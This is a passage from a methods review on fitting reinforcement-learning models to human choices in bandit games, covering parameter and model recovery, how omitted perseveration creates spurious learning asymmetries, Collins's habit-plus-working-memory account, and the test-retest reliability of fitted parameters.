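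Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022), in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, estimated learning rates. In their game, one card wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after the first 55 trials the cards swap win rates five times. Healthy volunteers played 160 trials in each of two sessions a week apart. The researchers fitted 24 models, simulated new players from the best model in each of two families, and refitted the models to the simulated choices.

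The best model overall had a single learning rate and separate sensitivities to wins and losses, which are how much each kind of outcome counts for the player. The best model in the other family had separate learning rates, separate inverse temperatures for choices after wins and after losses, and a weight for how much the player infers about the card she did not choose. The table gives the average correlations between true and recovered parameter values.

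| Model | Parameter | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learning rate | Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| | Sensitivity to wins | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| | Sensitivity to losses | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two learning rates | Learning rate for wins | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| | Learning rate for losses | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | Inverse temperature after wins | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| | Inverse temperature after losses | 0.79 | 0.84 |
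| | Weight on the unchosen card | 0.77 | 0.66 |

In a wider comparison of eight models, Waltmann and colleagues found that simpler models generally recovered better and that separate learning rates for wins and losses seemed particularly harmful to recovery. This agrees with Spektor and Kellen's ranking, although the game, the models and the fitting method were all different. The learning rate for losses recovered accurately, but the one for wins did not. This is probably because players win most of the time once they have found the better card. Another win then changes their estimates very little, whatever their learning rate, whereas a loss may make them switch.

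Waltmann and colleagues also credit part of the simpler model's success to its use of sensitivities instead of inverse temperatures, because they expect sensitivities to be easier to separate from the learning rate. This cannot be right for the most basic learner, whose choices determine only the product of sensitivity and inverse temperature. Any advantage must come from the more elaborate versions, where separate sensitivities to wins and losses make different predictions from separate inverse temperatures.

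The difficulty of recovering separate learning rates is a problem for psychiatry, because researchers often want to study those rates. Pike and Robinson, for instance, found a small difference between patients and healthy people in the learning rate for punishments. In Waltmann's game, of the two learning rates, only the one for losses recovers well. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports that the reward learning rate recovers better in a game with three machines, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.85, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for the punishment learning rate. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a recovery result from one game holds in another.

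### Two fitting methods, two sets of parameters

So far the differences in recovery have come mainly from the game and the model. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* holds both constant and changes only the fitting method, comparing a standard search algorithm with a neural network on ten data sets from people and animals playing various bandit games. The two methods explained the choices almost equally well but with different parameters. Two laboratories using different methods could therefore fit the same model to the same choices, report equally good fits, and disagree about how fast the participants learn.

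Real data cannot show which set of estimates is correct, so the paper supports the neural network with indirect evidence and simulation. The network's estimates lost less accuracy on new data and agreed better across repeated measurements of the same subject. On simulated choices, the network also came closer to the true parameters when data were scarce. The simulated result is the most direct evidence, because a method could give consistent estimates that are wrong.

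Waltmann and colleagues found an even larger effect of the fitting method. They simulated players in two sessions, with true parameters that mostly agreed well between sessions, and checked whether the estimates agreed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, maximum likelihood gave 0.18 to 0.27 for the three parameters of the simpler model. A hierarchical method that fitted both sessions together gave 0.71 to 0.87. Fitting sessions together can exaggerate the agreement, as they show in a separate simulation, but hardly by that much. In the model with two learning rates, agreement for the learning rate for wins was −0.18 even with the hierarchical method.

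This result is compatible with Spektor and Kellen's finding that priors helped little, because Gershman's priors came from maximum-likelihood estimates, many of them stuck at the edge of the range. In a hierarchical fit, players whose choices are uninformative have less influence on the group distribution. The fit also improves the recovery correlation by pulling the estimates for players with the least informative choices most strongly towards the average. Pulling every estimate by the same proportion would leave the correlation unchanged.

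A clinician with one patient has no group data from which to estimate a prior. Waltmann and colleagues suggest testing a large reference sample and using its distribution as the prior, as test developers do in other areas of psychology. This is Gershman's proposal with a prior built from better estimates. Spektor and Kellen's warning still applies, because the prior can make the patient's estimates worse if she does not belong to the population it came from.

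Simulated players are also more consistent than real ones, who sometimes stop paying attention. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, tested how much this matters. In their 180-trial game, players had to learn whether to press a button or hold still for each of four pictures. Even with perfectly attentive simulated players, most parameters fell short of the 0.7 correlation that Guo and colleagues had taken as their standard from earlier work, so they lowered the standard to 0.5. When they replaced 5% of the choices with random ones, the maximum-likelihood correlations dropped to around 0.5.

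A few random choices can distort parameter estimates because maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. The log-likelihood falls by 0.7 when the player picks an option the model gave a probability of 0.5, but by 3 when the model gave it only 0.05. Fitting can reduce these penalties by estimating that the player is less consistent than she is, and in this model the inverse temperature was distorted most.

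Random choices also made differences in learning rate harder to detect. At a strict significance threshold, maximum likelihood detected a medium-sized difference between two groups 93% of the time when players were attentive, but only 9% of the time when 5% of choices were random. With the same share of random choices, it detected a large difference only 4% of the time, which suggests that the random choices distorted the estimates as well as making them noisier. Fitting methods that limit the penalty for any single choice did better, and the best of them detected the medium difference 71% of the time. But that method failed to recover the inverse temperature, so it suits only researchers who need just the learning rate.

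### What good recovery depends on

The number of trials only partly explains how well parameters recover. Players made 100 choices in both Spektor and Kellen's study and Danwitz's, but recovery correlations were 0.22 to 0.69 in the first and 0.82 to 0.87 in the second. Guo and colleagues had 180 trials and still got worse recovery than Danwitz. More trials help within a given experiment, but they don't make up for a model in which different parameters can have similar effects on choices.

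Recovery depends more on whether the researcher has to infer something that the player is learning. Guo and colleagues also tested a task with no learning, in which people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The sums and delays are on the screen, so the researcher knows what the player is comparing. With only 60 choices, recovery was better than in the learning game, and two of the three parameters still had correlations of about 0.6 when a quarter of the choices were random. But a task without learning doesn't guarantee good recovery, since parameters recovered badly from Spektor and Kellen's gambles, which involved no learning either.

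Simpler models usually recover better, but a more complex model can do better still if it uses more of the data. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* describes a model of choices and reaction times that recovered its parameters better than a model of choices alone, despite having more parameters. Among fitting methods, hierarchical estimation has the best record in these studies, provided that the people in the group really are alike.

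Most recent papers that report a recovery test report good recovery. In *Self-esteem instability in major depressive disorder*, recovery correlations were between 0.88 and 0.99 for a model of how people revise their expectations after feedback. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports good recovery of separate learning rates for wins and losses from a single block of trials, except in players who chose nearly at random. This result is a counterexample to the pattern in Spektor and Kellen's and Waltmann's results, though the simulated learning rates covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which inflates correlations. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, a study of five tasks, found good or excellent recovery for all parameters except one, which recovered at about 0.46.

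These papers can't show how often recovery fails. A researcher who finds poor recovery before collecting data has good reason to change the game or drop the model, and the failed version may never be published. Papers about method have the opposite bias, because they are often written in response to a model's failure. So Spektor and Kellen's figures are no more typical than those in the recent studies.

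Researchers also choose the range of parameter values over which they test recovery. *Building momentum*, a study of how people persist with long-term goals, includes a discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Values near 0.5 did not recover well. Because most participants' estimates lay between 0.9 and 1, the researchers tested recovery from 0.6 to 1. They explain this openly, and it is reasonable to leave out values that participants don't have. But a good correlation between 0.6 and 1 is weak evidence that the method can distinguish 0.92 from 0.97, the kind of difference found among the participants.

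Researchers began to rely on some models before testing parameter recovery. Danwitz and colleagues write that they and others had somewhat neglected recovery for the Kalman filter model, even though they had already used it to compare people with gambling problems and healthy volunteers. When the model was tested, recovery was good.

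## Model recovery and mistaken mechanisms

A researcher who reports that a patient learns slowly from losses is claiming both that the patient's learning rate has a certain value and that the patient learns in the way the researcher's model describes. Parameter recovery tests whether the learning rate could be estimated accurately if the model were correct. To support the claim that the model is correct, researchers usually fit several models to the same choices and keep the one that fits best.

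Model recovery tests whether that comparison works. The researcher simulates players from each model, fits every model to every simulated player, and counts how often the comparison picks the model that generated the choices.

### What a win for a model is worth

A model with more parameters almost always fits better, because it can also adapt to accidents in the data. Researchers therefore penalise each parameter. Two common measures are the Bayesian and Akaike information criteria, for which lower values are better:

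BIC = −2 log L + k log T

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

Here L is the model's maximum likelihood, k is its number of parameters, and T is the number of choices. With 1,000 choices, log T is 6.9, so an extra parameter improves BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5, compared with 1 for AIC.

Wilson and Collins tested five models on their two-armed bandit. The first chooses at random, perhaps with a preference for one machine. The second stays after a win and switches after a loss, with occasional slips. The third is the standard learning model, the fourth is pure perseveration, and the fifth combines the two. They simulated 100 players from each model, compared the fits by BIC, and recorded the results in a confusion matrix. Each cell gives the percentage of players simulated with the row's model for whom the column's model fit best. If recovery is perfect, every cell on the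 diagonal is 100%.

The comparison recognised every random presser but only 30% of the players who combined learning with perseveration. It would be natural to conclude that a win for random pressing is trustworthy and a win for the combined model is not. In fact the reverse is true. With real data, the researcher knows which model won and wants to know which one generated the choices. The inversion matrix gives that probability, which follows from the confusion matrix by Bayes' rule:

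P(A generated the data, given that A won) = P(A wins on A's data) × P(A) / sum over all models M of P(A wins on M's data) × P(M)

P(A) is the probability of model A before the comparison. Suppose there are only two models, and A wins for 90% of the players that come from A and 40% of those that come from B. With 100 players of each kind, A wins 130 times and is right 90 times, so a player for whom A wins comes from A with probability 0.69. If earlier evidence gave A only a 20% chance, then out of 100 players, 20 come from A and 80 from B. A wins for 18 of the first group and 32 of the second, so it is right 18 times out of 50, or 0.36. That is higher than the 0.20 A started with, but B is still more probable.

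B is recovered on only 60% of its own players, less often than A. But if the two models are equally likely beforehand, a win for B is right 60 times out of 70 (0.86), because B rarely wins on A's players. Wilson and Collins's example shows the same pattern. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, a win for random pressing is right only 54% of the time, while a win for the combined model is right 97% of the time. The 54% implies that random pressing won on about a fifth of the players from the other four models.

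Many of those players were very noisy because Wilson and Collins drew the inverse temperatures from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which put nearly two thirds of them below 1. Such a player's choices contain too little information to justify the extra parameters. When Wilson and Collins added 1 to every inverse temperature, the models became much easier to tell apart. Like a parameter-recovery result, a confusion matrix therefore applies only to the range of parameters used in the simulations.

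The complexity penalty can also cause model recovery to fail. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, used model recovery to check BIC on a family of learning models, found that it penalised complexity far too heavily, and switched to AIC.

### Models inside other models

Danwitz and colleagues checked five models of their game with drifting payouts, using 64 simulated players per model and 300 trials per player. Three were versions of the Kalman filter model. The full version has both perseveration and a bonus for exploring uncertain machines, the second has only the bonus, and the third has neither. These three models are nested, meaning that setting a parameter to zero turns a larger model into a smaller one. The other two models used the delta rule, one with a single learning rate and the other with separate rates for outcomes better and worse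 than expected.

The comparison correctly identified the full model for 80% of the players simulated with it, and 84% of the players it assigned to the full model had been simulated with that model. For the version without perseveration, the figures were 47% and 71%. These were probably lower because Danwitz and colleagues took this version's exploration bonuses from estimates for real people, which had a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.76. Many simulated players therefore had a bonus close to zero, and when the bonus is exactly zero, this version is the same as the simplest model.

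Summing the evidence over all 64 players made the true model win every time, but this helps only researchers willing to assume that everyone in the group uses the same model.

The comparison easily distinguished Kalman filter players from delta-rule players, but could hardly distinguish the two delta-rule models from each other. This is surprising because the simulated players' two learning rates were independent and must often have differed considerably. Danwitz and colleagues say the range of parameters they simulated may be the cause. If it isn't, data from this game are unlikely to show that a particular person learns differently from good and bad outcomes.

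A more serious problem is that leaving one mechanism out of a model can distort the estimate of another. In 2006, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues compared three models of this game, none of which included perseveration, and found no evidence of an exploration bonus. In the human data behind Danwitz and colleagues' simulations, the average bonus was 0.98 when the model included perseveration and 0.15 when it did not. A person who stays with a familiar machine out of habit looks like someone who avoids uncertain machines, so fitting her choices without a perseveration term lowers the estimated bonus.

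This is misspecification, a mismatch between the fitted model and the process that produced the data. Model recovery detects it only if one of the candidate models includes the missing process. Wilson and Collins point out that a comparison can only show which of the models considered fits best, and that there are infinitely many others. A set of models can have a perfect confusion matrix even if none of them describes how people behave.

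### Do people learn more from good outcomes?

In 2017, two groups reported that people learn faster from outcomes that are better than expected than from worse ones. Germain Lefebvre and colleagues interpreted this as a bias towards good news. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had players choose between two machines and also showed them what the other machine would have paid. Players learned more when their own machine won and when the other machine lost, which Palminteri's group called a confirmation bias. Other researchers have since linked such asymmetries to depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and political polarisation.

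Someone who learns little from losses will tend to repeat a choice that has just failed. So will someone who learns equally from wins and losses but perseverates. To include perseveration, researchers give each machine a choice trace, C, which rises towards 1 when the player picks that machine and falls towards 0 when she picks the other:

C(new) = C + τ(1 − C) for the chosen machine, and C(new) = C − τC for the other

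P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(left) − Q(right)) − φ(C(left) − C(right))))

The parameter φ is the strength of perseveration, and τ sets how quickly the trace changes. Only the last choice counts if τ is 1, but perseveration is gradual for smaller values because older choices count as well.

The table compares three players who value both machines at 0.5, have a β of 5, and start by playing left. The first has a learning rate of 0.8 for wins and 0 for losses. The other two have a learning rate of 0.4 for both. One tends to repeat only her last choice (φ = 1, τ = 1), while the other perseverates gradually (φ = 2, τ = 0.5). The table shows each player's probability of playing left again.

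| Outcomes on the left machine | Learns only from wins | Learns from both, repeats last choice | Learns from both, gradual perseveration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Loss, loss | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Win, win | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

After one outcome, the three players are indistinguishable. After two losses, the player who repeats only her last choice has become much more willing to switch, while the gradual perseverator still behaves almost exactly like someone who ignores losses.

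Palminteri's group had included a model with perseveration in their comparison, and the model with asymmetric learning fitted better. But perseveration in their model depended only on the last choice. The asymmetric model may well have been the best of the candidates and still have had the wrong mechanism.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, first showed in simulation that asymmetric learning and perseveration can be mistaken for each other. They simulated players who learned at a rate of 0.5 from both kinds of outcome and perseverated gradually. When they fitted a model with two learning rates and no perseveration, they found an asymmetry that did not exist. They also simulated players who learned asymmetrically, and fitting a model with one learning rate and perseveration led them to find false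 perseveration. A hybrid model with both processes gave the right answer in each case.

They then had 143 people play online, with and without feedback about the other machine. Without perseveration in the model, the usual asymmetry appeared in both versions. Adding perseveration for only the last choice reduced the asymmetry, and adding gradual perseveration removed it. The same happened when they reanalysed the version of Palminteri's experiment in which the 20 players saw only their own outcomes. In the version with full feedback, the confirmation bias was much weaker but still statistically detectable.

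At least one asymmetry remained. In 2012, Yael Niv and colleagues found that 16 people playing a game with risky options learned more from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. Sugawara and Katahira found the same asymmetry with the hybrid model, and hardly any perseveration. They suggest that the game's forced choices may have kept players from settling into a habit.

In their model-recovery test, the true model won in nine of the ten simulated cases. The exception was a player with both perseveration and a confirmation bias who sees both machines' outcomes, for whom the rival models fitted about equally well. A defender of the confirmation bias would now expect this kind of player. A win for pure perseveration in the full-feedback game is therefore weak evidence against the bias, and the hybrid model's estimates matter more.

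Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which pools nine experiments from four papers, with 363 people and 126,192 trials. He agreed that gradual perseveration significantly reduces the estimated bias. But the bias remained in the pooled data and was significantly above zero in most experiments, so he concluded that it is a robust feature of human learning.

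This reply assumes that the hybrid model separates the two processes accurately. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, tested that assumption on data from the same four papers, which they count as ten experiments. They fitted a model with perseveration and equal learning rates to each participant's data, used the fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 players per participant, and then fitted the hybrid model to the simulated data. In nearly every experiment, the hybrid model's fits showed a confirmation bias, even though all the simulated players had learned symmetrically.

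Part of the error came from the fitting method. Researchers in this field had used MAP estimation, with a prior that pulled the strength of perseveration towards zero. When the fit underestimates perseveration, a gap between the learning rates can account for the repeated choices instead. In simulations from the hybrid model, this method underestimated perseveration by 0.29 on average and overestimated the confirmation bias by 0.03. Maximum likelihood estimation was more accurate but still produced a small confirmation bias in players who had none.

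The rest of the error comes from having too few trials. Maximum likelihood then underestimates both learning rates, especially the one for disconfirming outcomes, which creates a gap between them. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated longer and longer versions of one experiment, and the spurious bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials. With the usual priors, it took about 100,000 trials. In the ten real experiments, each person made between 96 and 720 choices.

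They therefore tested whether the estimated bias was larger than symmetric learners would produce, rather than whether it was above zero. For an experiment with 20 participants, they pooled all the spurious biases from the simulated players, drew 20 at random, and averaged them. They repeated this 10,000 times to find the range of average biases to expect if no participant is biased. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as large as the real participants' average.

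| Measure of the bias | Significant with the hybrid model and priors | Significant in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two learning rates | 6 of 10 experiments | 5 of 10 |
| Difference divided by their sum | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Only three experiments pass the new test on both measures. Across all ten, however, the bias is larger than symmetric learning would produce (p < 0.001 on both measures). Some experiments may have failed the test because their samples were small, as several had only 20 to 30 participants. Small samples cannot explain the results from Sugawara and Katahira's 143 players, who showed no significant bias in either version of the game on either measure.

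Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that the hybrid model tends to indicate a confirmation bias where there is none, so its positive results deserve more suspicion than its negative ones. This makes Sugawara and Katahira's finding of no bias more credible and Palminteri's experiment-by-experiment results less so. The evidence now favours a real asymmetry in some experiments, but a smaller one than researchers first reported.

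Even that conclusion depends on which rival explanations one considers. The new test can reject symmetric learning combined with gradual perseveration, but Vidal-Perez and colleagues list several other processes that also make people repeat choices. A player may lower her estimate of the machine she didn't choose whenever the chosen one pays. Her learning rate may fall as the game becomes familiar, so that it takes many losses to change her mind. Or she may come to like a machine more because she chose it. Any of these might be mistaken for a learning asymmetry, and nobody can test them all at once with a few hundred choices.

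The same error could affect clinical conclusions. Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention a report that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from bad outcomes. If these patients perseverate more, some of that perseveration would appear as a learning asymmetry when the hybrid model is fitted, even if the disorder has no effect on learning.

A better game might separate confirmation bias from perseveration without relying on fitted parameters. Most existing behavioural tests don't separate them. For example, both would slow adaptation when the machines swap payouts. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a game with four machines, two with a high average payout and two with a low one. In each pair, one machine's payouts vary widely and the other's vary little. Players first choose between high and low machines and see both outcomes. They then choose between machines with the same average,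 without feedback.

A player with a confirmation bias gives extra weight to the best payouts of the machines she usually chose, so she should prefer the more variable of the two high-paying machines. She also gives extra weight to the worst payouts of the machines she usually rejected, so she should prefer the less variable of the two low-paying ones. A player who just likes risk would prefer the more variable machine in both pairs. In simulations, players who learned symmetrically and perseverated had no preference in either pair, because they had chosen the two machines in each pair about equally often.

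### What a missing habit does to the other parameters

Leaving out perseveration also distorts models that aren't used to study asymmetry. In an online game, 453 people repeatedly chose between two pictures of monsters. On each trial, one monster carried a gain of 15 points, and one (sometimes the same one) carried a loss of 15. In one block of 100 trials, the gain was with the better monster 85% of the time, the loss was equally likely to be with either, and the better monster changed occasionally. In the other block, gains and losses swapped roles. A model with gradual perseveration fitted the choices better than both a model without perseveration and one with perseveration based only on the last choice, in both blocks and again when people returned six weeks later.

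Leaving perseveration out of the model made the estimated learning rates too low and the inverse temperatures too high. In simulations with a typical strength of perseveration, this omission roughly halved the estimated learning rates and doubled the estimated inverse temperature.

The two errors are connected. A low learning rate keeps a player's estimates stable, so she will probably prefer the same machine on the next trial, which looks like a habit. But it also keeps the estimates close together, so the fitted inverse temperature has to be higher to make her choices consistent enough. Simulations support this account. Fixing the inverse temperature at its true value did not correct the learning rate, but fixing the learning rate at its true value removed much of the error in the inverse temperature.

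The distortion can create a spurious psychological finding. Earlier experiments had suggested that people learn faster from outcomes that keep changing than from stable ones. Without perseveration in the model, the 453 players showed this pattern clearly for both gains and losses. With perseveration, the effect shrank to less than a fifth and was no longer significant for losses. Simulated players who perseverated but learned equally fast in the stable and changing blocks also showed the pattern when the fitted model left out perseveration. The original idea could still be correct, because at least one other experiment has found faster learning in changing conditions with a model that includes perseveration.

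In the same data, estimated learning rates were higher for gains than for losses whether or not the model included perseveration, but the difference was more consistent when it did. The disputed comparison is between outcomes that are better and worse than expected, not between gains and losses. Still, the result shows that omitting a process can obscure a difference between learning rates as well as create one, so researchers cannot assume the direction of the error.

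### Learning without a standard learning process

In these examples, researchers kept the delta rule and argued about what to add to it. Collins questioned the delta rule itself. She reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants in total, including children, healthy adults and people with schizophrenia.

In six of the data sets, people learned which of three keys to press for each picture. Each picture had one correct key, and the feedback was always accurate. Blocks contained two to six pictures. People quickly learned two pictures almost perfectly, but with six they improved slowly. Collins and Michael Frank had explained this in 2012 with a mixture of two processes. Working memory stores the latest outcome immediately but forgets it quickly and has room for only a few pictures. A standard delta-rule learner is slower but has no such limit, and it contributes more when there are too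 many pictures to remember.

The model reproduced people's learning curves well. Collins then looked at their mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, so for every error she could count how often the person had already pressed that key for that picture and how often they had pressed the other wrong one. A delta-rule learner lowers its estimate for a key each time that key turns out to be wrong, so when it makes another mistake, it should tend to choose the wrong key it has tried less often.

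With few pictures, when people made an error, they tended to press the wrong key they had tried less often. This tendency disappeared with six pictures in four of the five data sets that tested that many. Late in learning, people in two data sets even favoured the wrong key they had already pressed more often. Random errors cannot explain this pattern, because enough noise to produce it would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

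No version of the 2012 model matched these errors. Collins tried one in which the delta-rule learner ignores wrong answers, but it still avoided past mistakes more than people did, because working memory stores errors and still influences some choices with six pictures. Some process had to be drawing people back to keys they had already pressed.

Her solution was to replace the delta-rule learner with a habit-like process:

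H(new) = H + α(1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key. It increases whenever the player presses that key, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and a link starts at 0.33. After a wrong answer, the delta rule would lower it to 0.30, while the habit rule raises it to 0.40. A player with only this habit would never do better than chance. But working memory leads the player to press the right key often enough that pressing it becomes a habit, which then produces the correct answer when working memory fails.

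This model fitted best in all six data sets and reproduced the repeated errors. It also fitted best in the seventh, where the feedback was sometimes false. Collins concludes that neither process is reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The habit process does not use rewards, and working memory uses them but is limited in how much it can hold and for how long.

The result is strong evidence against the older model, but weaker evidence that people have no standard learning process. A model with all three processes also reproduced the errors, although it fitted worse than the model with two, and Collins accepts that a different game might reveal a larger role for the delta rule. The seventh data set is also less decisive than it looks, because she dealt with its unreliable feedback by letting the working-memory process average over several outcomes. This makes the process a delta rule with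 forgetting, so the difference between working memory and reinforcement learning in that experiment is partly a matter of naming.

The practical consequences remain even if later evidence supports the delta rule. Researchers have used the 2012 model to describe learning in schizophrenia and to look for prediction errors in brain scans. If the slow process ignores outcomes, its fitted learning rate measures how fast a habit forms, and the computed prediction errors have the wrong sign after mistakes.

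### Why good fit and good recovery missed these errors

A good fit is weak evidence that a model includes every relevant process, because its parameters can reproduce the effects of a missing one. If people repeat choices out of habit, fitting the model with two learning rates gives a lower estimate of the learning rate for losses. The model still fits well, but the estimate that the researcher wants to interpret is wrong.

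Parameter recovery cannot reveal the error because the missing process is absent from both the simulation and the fit. When Sugawara and Katahira simulated players who learned asymmetrically, the model with two learning rates and no perseveration recovered the asymmetry well, which would have reassured a researcher who ran only that test. Fitting the same model to simulated players who had no asymmetry produced a false one, but a researcher would run this second test only after suspecting perseveration. The hybrid model's parameters also seemed to recover well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.98 in Sugawara and Katahira's experiment. Those correlations are compatible with the bias that Vidal-Perez and colleagues found later, because a constant error does not change a correlation.

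Collecting more data can correct errors caused by sloppiness, but not those caused by misspecification, where the model leaves out the right process. The hybrid model includes perseveration, so its spurious asymmetry shrinks as trials accumulate, however slowly. In a model without perseveration, the estimates settle on whatever values best imitate it, and more trials make the researcher more confident in those wrong values.

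Exposing the errors required a rival explanation and an experiment that could produce situations where the two explanations predict different behaviour. Collins could test which mistake people repeated because her participants had two wrong keys to choose from. A game with two slot machines has only one wrong choice, so it doesn't allow this test. When Collins simulated such a game, the habit process, guided by a simple memory of the last outcomes, ended up choosing much like a standard reward learner.

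## Reliability and meaning of recovered parameters

Even when parameters recover well and the model includes the processes that matter, the estimates describe only how a person played one game in one session, and most uses of them require more than that. Researchers who measure patients' learning rates before and after treatment assume that the rates would have stayed about the same without treatment. Researchers who compare studies assume that the learning rate from one game means the same as the learning rate from another. And psychiatrists are interested in learning rates because they expect them to be related to something outside the game, such as symptoms. A recovery test cannot check any of this, because simulated players have no second session, no other games and no symptoms.

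### Five tasks and 548 people

*The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, published in July 2026 by Alexandra Pike and colleagues, tests all of these assumptions on one sample. In the study, 548 UK adults did five tasks online. In a bandit game, people chose among four doors whose chances of a win and of a loss drifted separately over 200 choices. In an effort task, they accepted or refused offers of points for sorting digits under time pressure. An exploration task had pairs of slot machines with steady or variable payouts, and a gambling task offered a choice between a sure sum and an even bet. The last task measured reward bias by having people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, knowing that one answer paid more often. The researchers fitted five models to each task and kept the best. Two weeks later, 115 participants repeated all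 five tasks.

Pike and colleagues found excellent recovery for most parameters, with correlations above 0.75, but the estimates were less stable over time. Test-retest reliability, usually measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), averaged 0.43 across parameters. The ICC is 1 if everyone gets the same estimate both times and about 0 if a person's two estimates are no more alike than those of two strangers. Fitting both sessions with one joint model raised the average to 0.64, but three of the four parameters in the reward-bias task had a reliability of zero by either method.

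The average of 0.64 comes from the joint model, which estimates how closely people's underlying parameters agree between sessions after allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate. The average of 0.43 measures how closely two estimates of the same person's parameters agree, so it is the relevant figure for a clinician who has only one estimate for a patient.

Parameters with similar roles were mostly unrelated across tasks, except for a group that act like an inverse temperature. The most closely related pair, from the bandit and exploration tasks, had an absolute correlation of 0.23, or 0.35 in a joint model, where they shared about 12% of their variance. Learning rates showed no such link between the two tasks that had them. This is weak evidence about learning rates in general, because one of those tasks was the reward-bias task, where most parameters had no reliability.

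The links with symptoms were weaker still. Two of the ten planned tests were significant, both at p ≈ 0.02 without correction for multiple testing. People with more anxiety and low mood were less sensitive to reward in the effort task (r = −0.10), and people with more apathy and anhedonia were less sensitive to reward in the reward-bias task (r = −0.10). The second link nearly disappeared in a joint model, and it involves the one parameter that recovered poorly. The paper's abstract names the bandit and effort tasks as the two related to symptoms, which does not match these planned tests. In a wider search across all parameters and questionnaires, no link remained significant after correction.

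### How noise weakens a correlation

Weak links like these could in principle be strong ones blurred by measurement error. This effect is called attenuation, and its size is easy to calculate if the errors are random:

observed correlation = true correlation × correlation of the estimates with the true values

Suppose the true correlation between learning rate and symptoms is 0.30, and the estimated learning rates correlate 0.6 with the true ones. The researcher will then observe a correlation of about 0.18. She needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 240 for a correlation of 0.18. Errors in the symptom questionnaire reduce the observed correlation by a further factor.

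Test-retest reliability gives another way to estimate this loss. If people's true values do not change and the errors in the two sessions are independent, the correlation between the two sessions' estimates is the square of their correlation with the true values. Estimates that correlate 0.6 with the true values then correlate only 0.36 with each other. This is why Waltmann and colleagues describe reliability as an upper bound on the correlations a measure can have with symptoms or brain data.

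Imprecise estimates also weaken comparisons between groups. If patients and volunteers truly differ by half a standard deviation, estimates that correlate 0.6 with the truth within each group will show a difference of only 0.3 standard deviations, and the researcher will need about 175 people per group instead of 64 to detect it. Karvelis, Paulus and Diaconescu (2023), in *Individual differences in computational psychiatry*, reviewed the evidence on such measures and warned that poor reliability puts even group comparisons at risk. A large enough difference can still be detected, however. In *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, patients with substance use disorders made less certain decisions than healthy people, and still did a year later, although individual estimates were only moderately stable.

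The symptom links in Pike's study remain weak after correcting for attenuation. If the estimates correlate 0.75 with the true values, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of 0.13. Using the average retest reliability instead gives about 0.15. With 548 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.12 or more, so it would probably have found a moderate link if one existed, but it could easily have missed a very small one.

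### The same person a few weeks later

Estimates of reliability vary widely. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser, 2023) reports some of the most favourable. Fifty healthy volunteers played a four-armed bandit with drifting wins and losses in two sessions two weeks apart. With hierarchical estimation, the ICC was 0.60 for the reward learning rate, 0.63 for the punishment learning rate, and about 0.5 for the two sensitivities. A joint model of both sessions raised these four figures to between 0.64 and 0.85. A fifth parameter, for random lapses, had no reliability by either method and also recovered poorly.

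In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) found much lower reliability over five weeks. They tested 69 people on a two-armed bandit with fixed payouts and another 47 on a game in which the better option changed. They also simulated 100 players whose parameters stayed the same, to see how much agreement their method could detect. The table gives the ICCs for a model with two learning rates, fitted by hierarchical estimation.

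| Game | Parameter | Real people | Simulated players who never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payouts | Learning rate for gains | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| | Learning rate for losses | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| | Inverse temperature | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Changing payouts | Learning rate for gains | about 0.01 | 0.58 |
| | Learning rate for losses | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| | Inverse temperature | 0.61 | 0.90 |

For comparison, the same people's scores on personality questionnaires had ICCs of 0.67 to 0.93, and a short reasoning test had 0.60.

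Schaaf and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two columns that people had changed. Real change probably explains part of the gap, but lapses of attention may also explain some of it, since Guo and colleagues found that a few random choices are enough to distort an estimate.

Fitting methods explain only some of the disagreement between the two studies. Schaaf and colleagues also used hierarchical estimation, which improved reliability compared with maximum likelihood, but modelling both sessions jointly improved it little further. Their participants waited longer between sessions and played different games. The studies also interpret ICCs on different scales, so a value of 0.45 counts as fair on the one Mkrtchian and Pike use but poor on Schaaf's.

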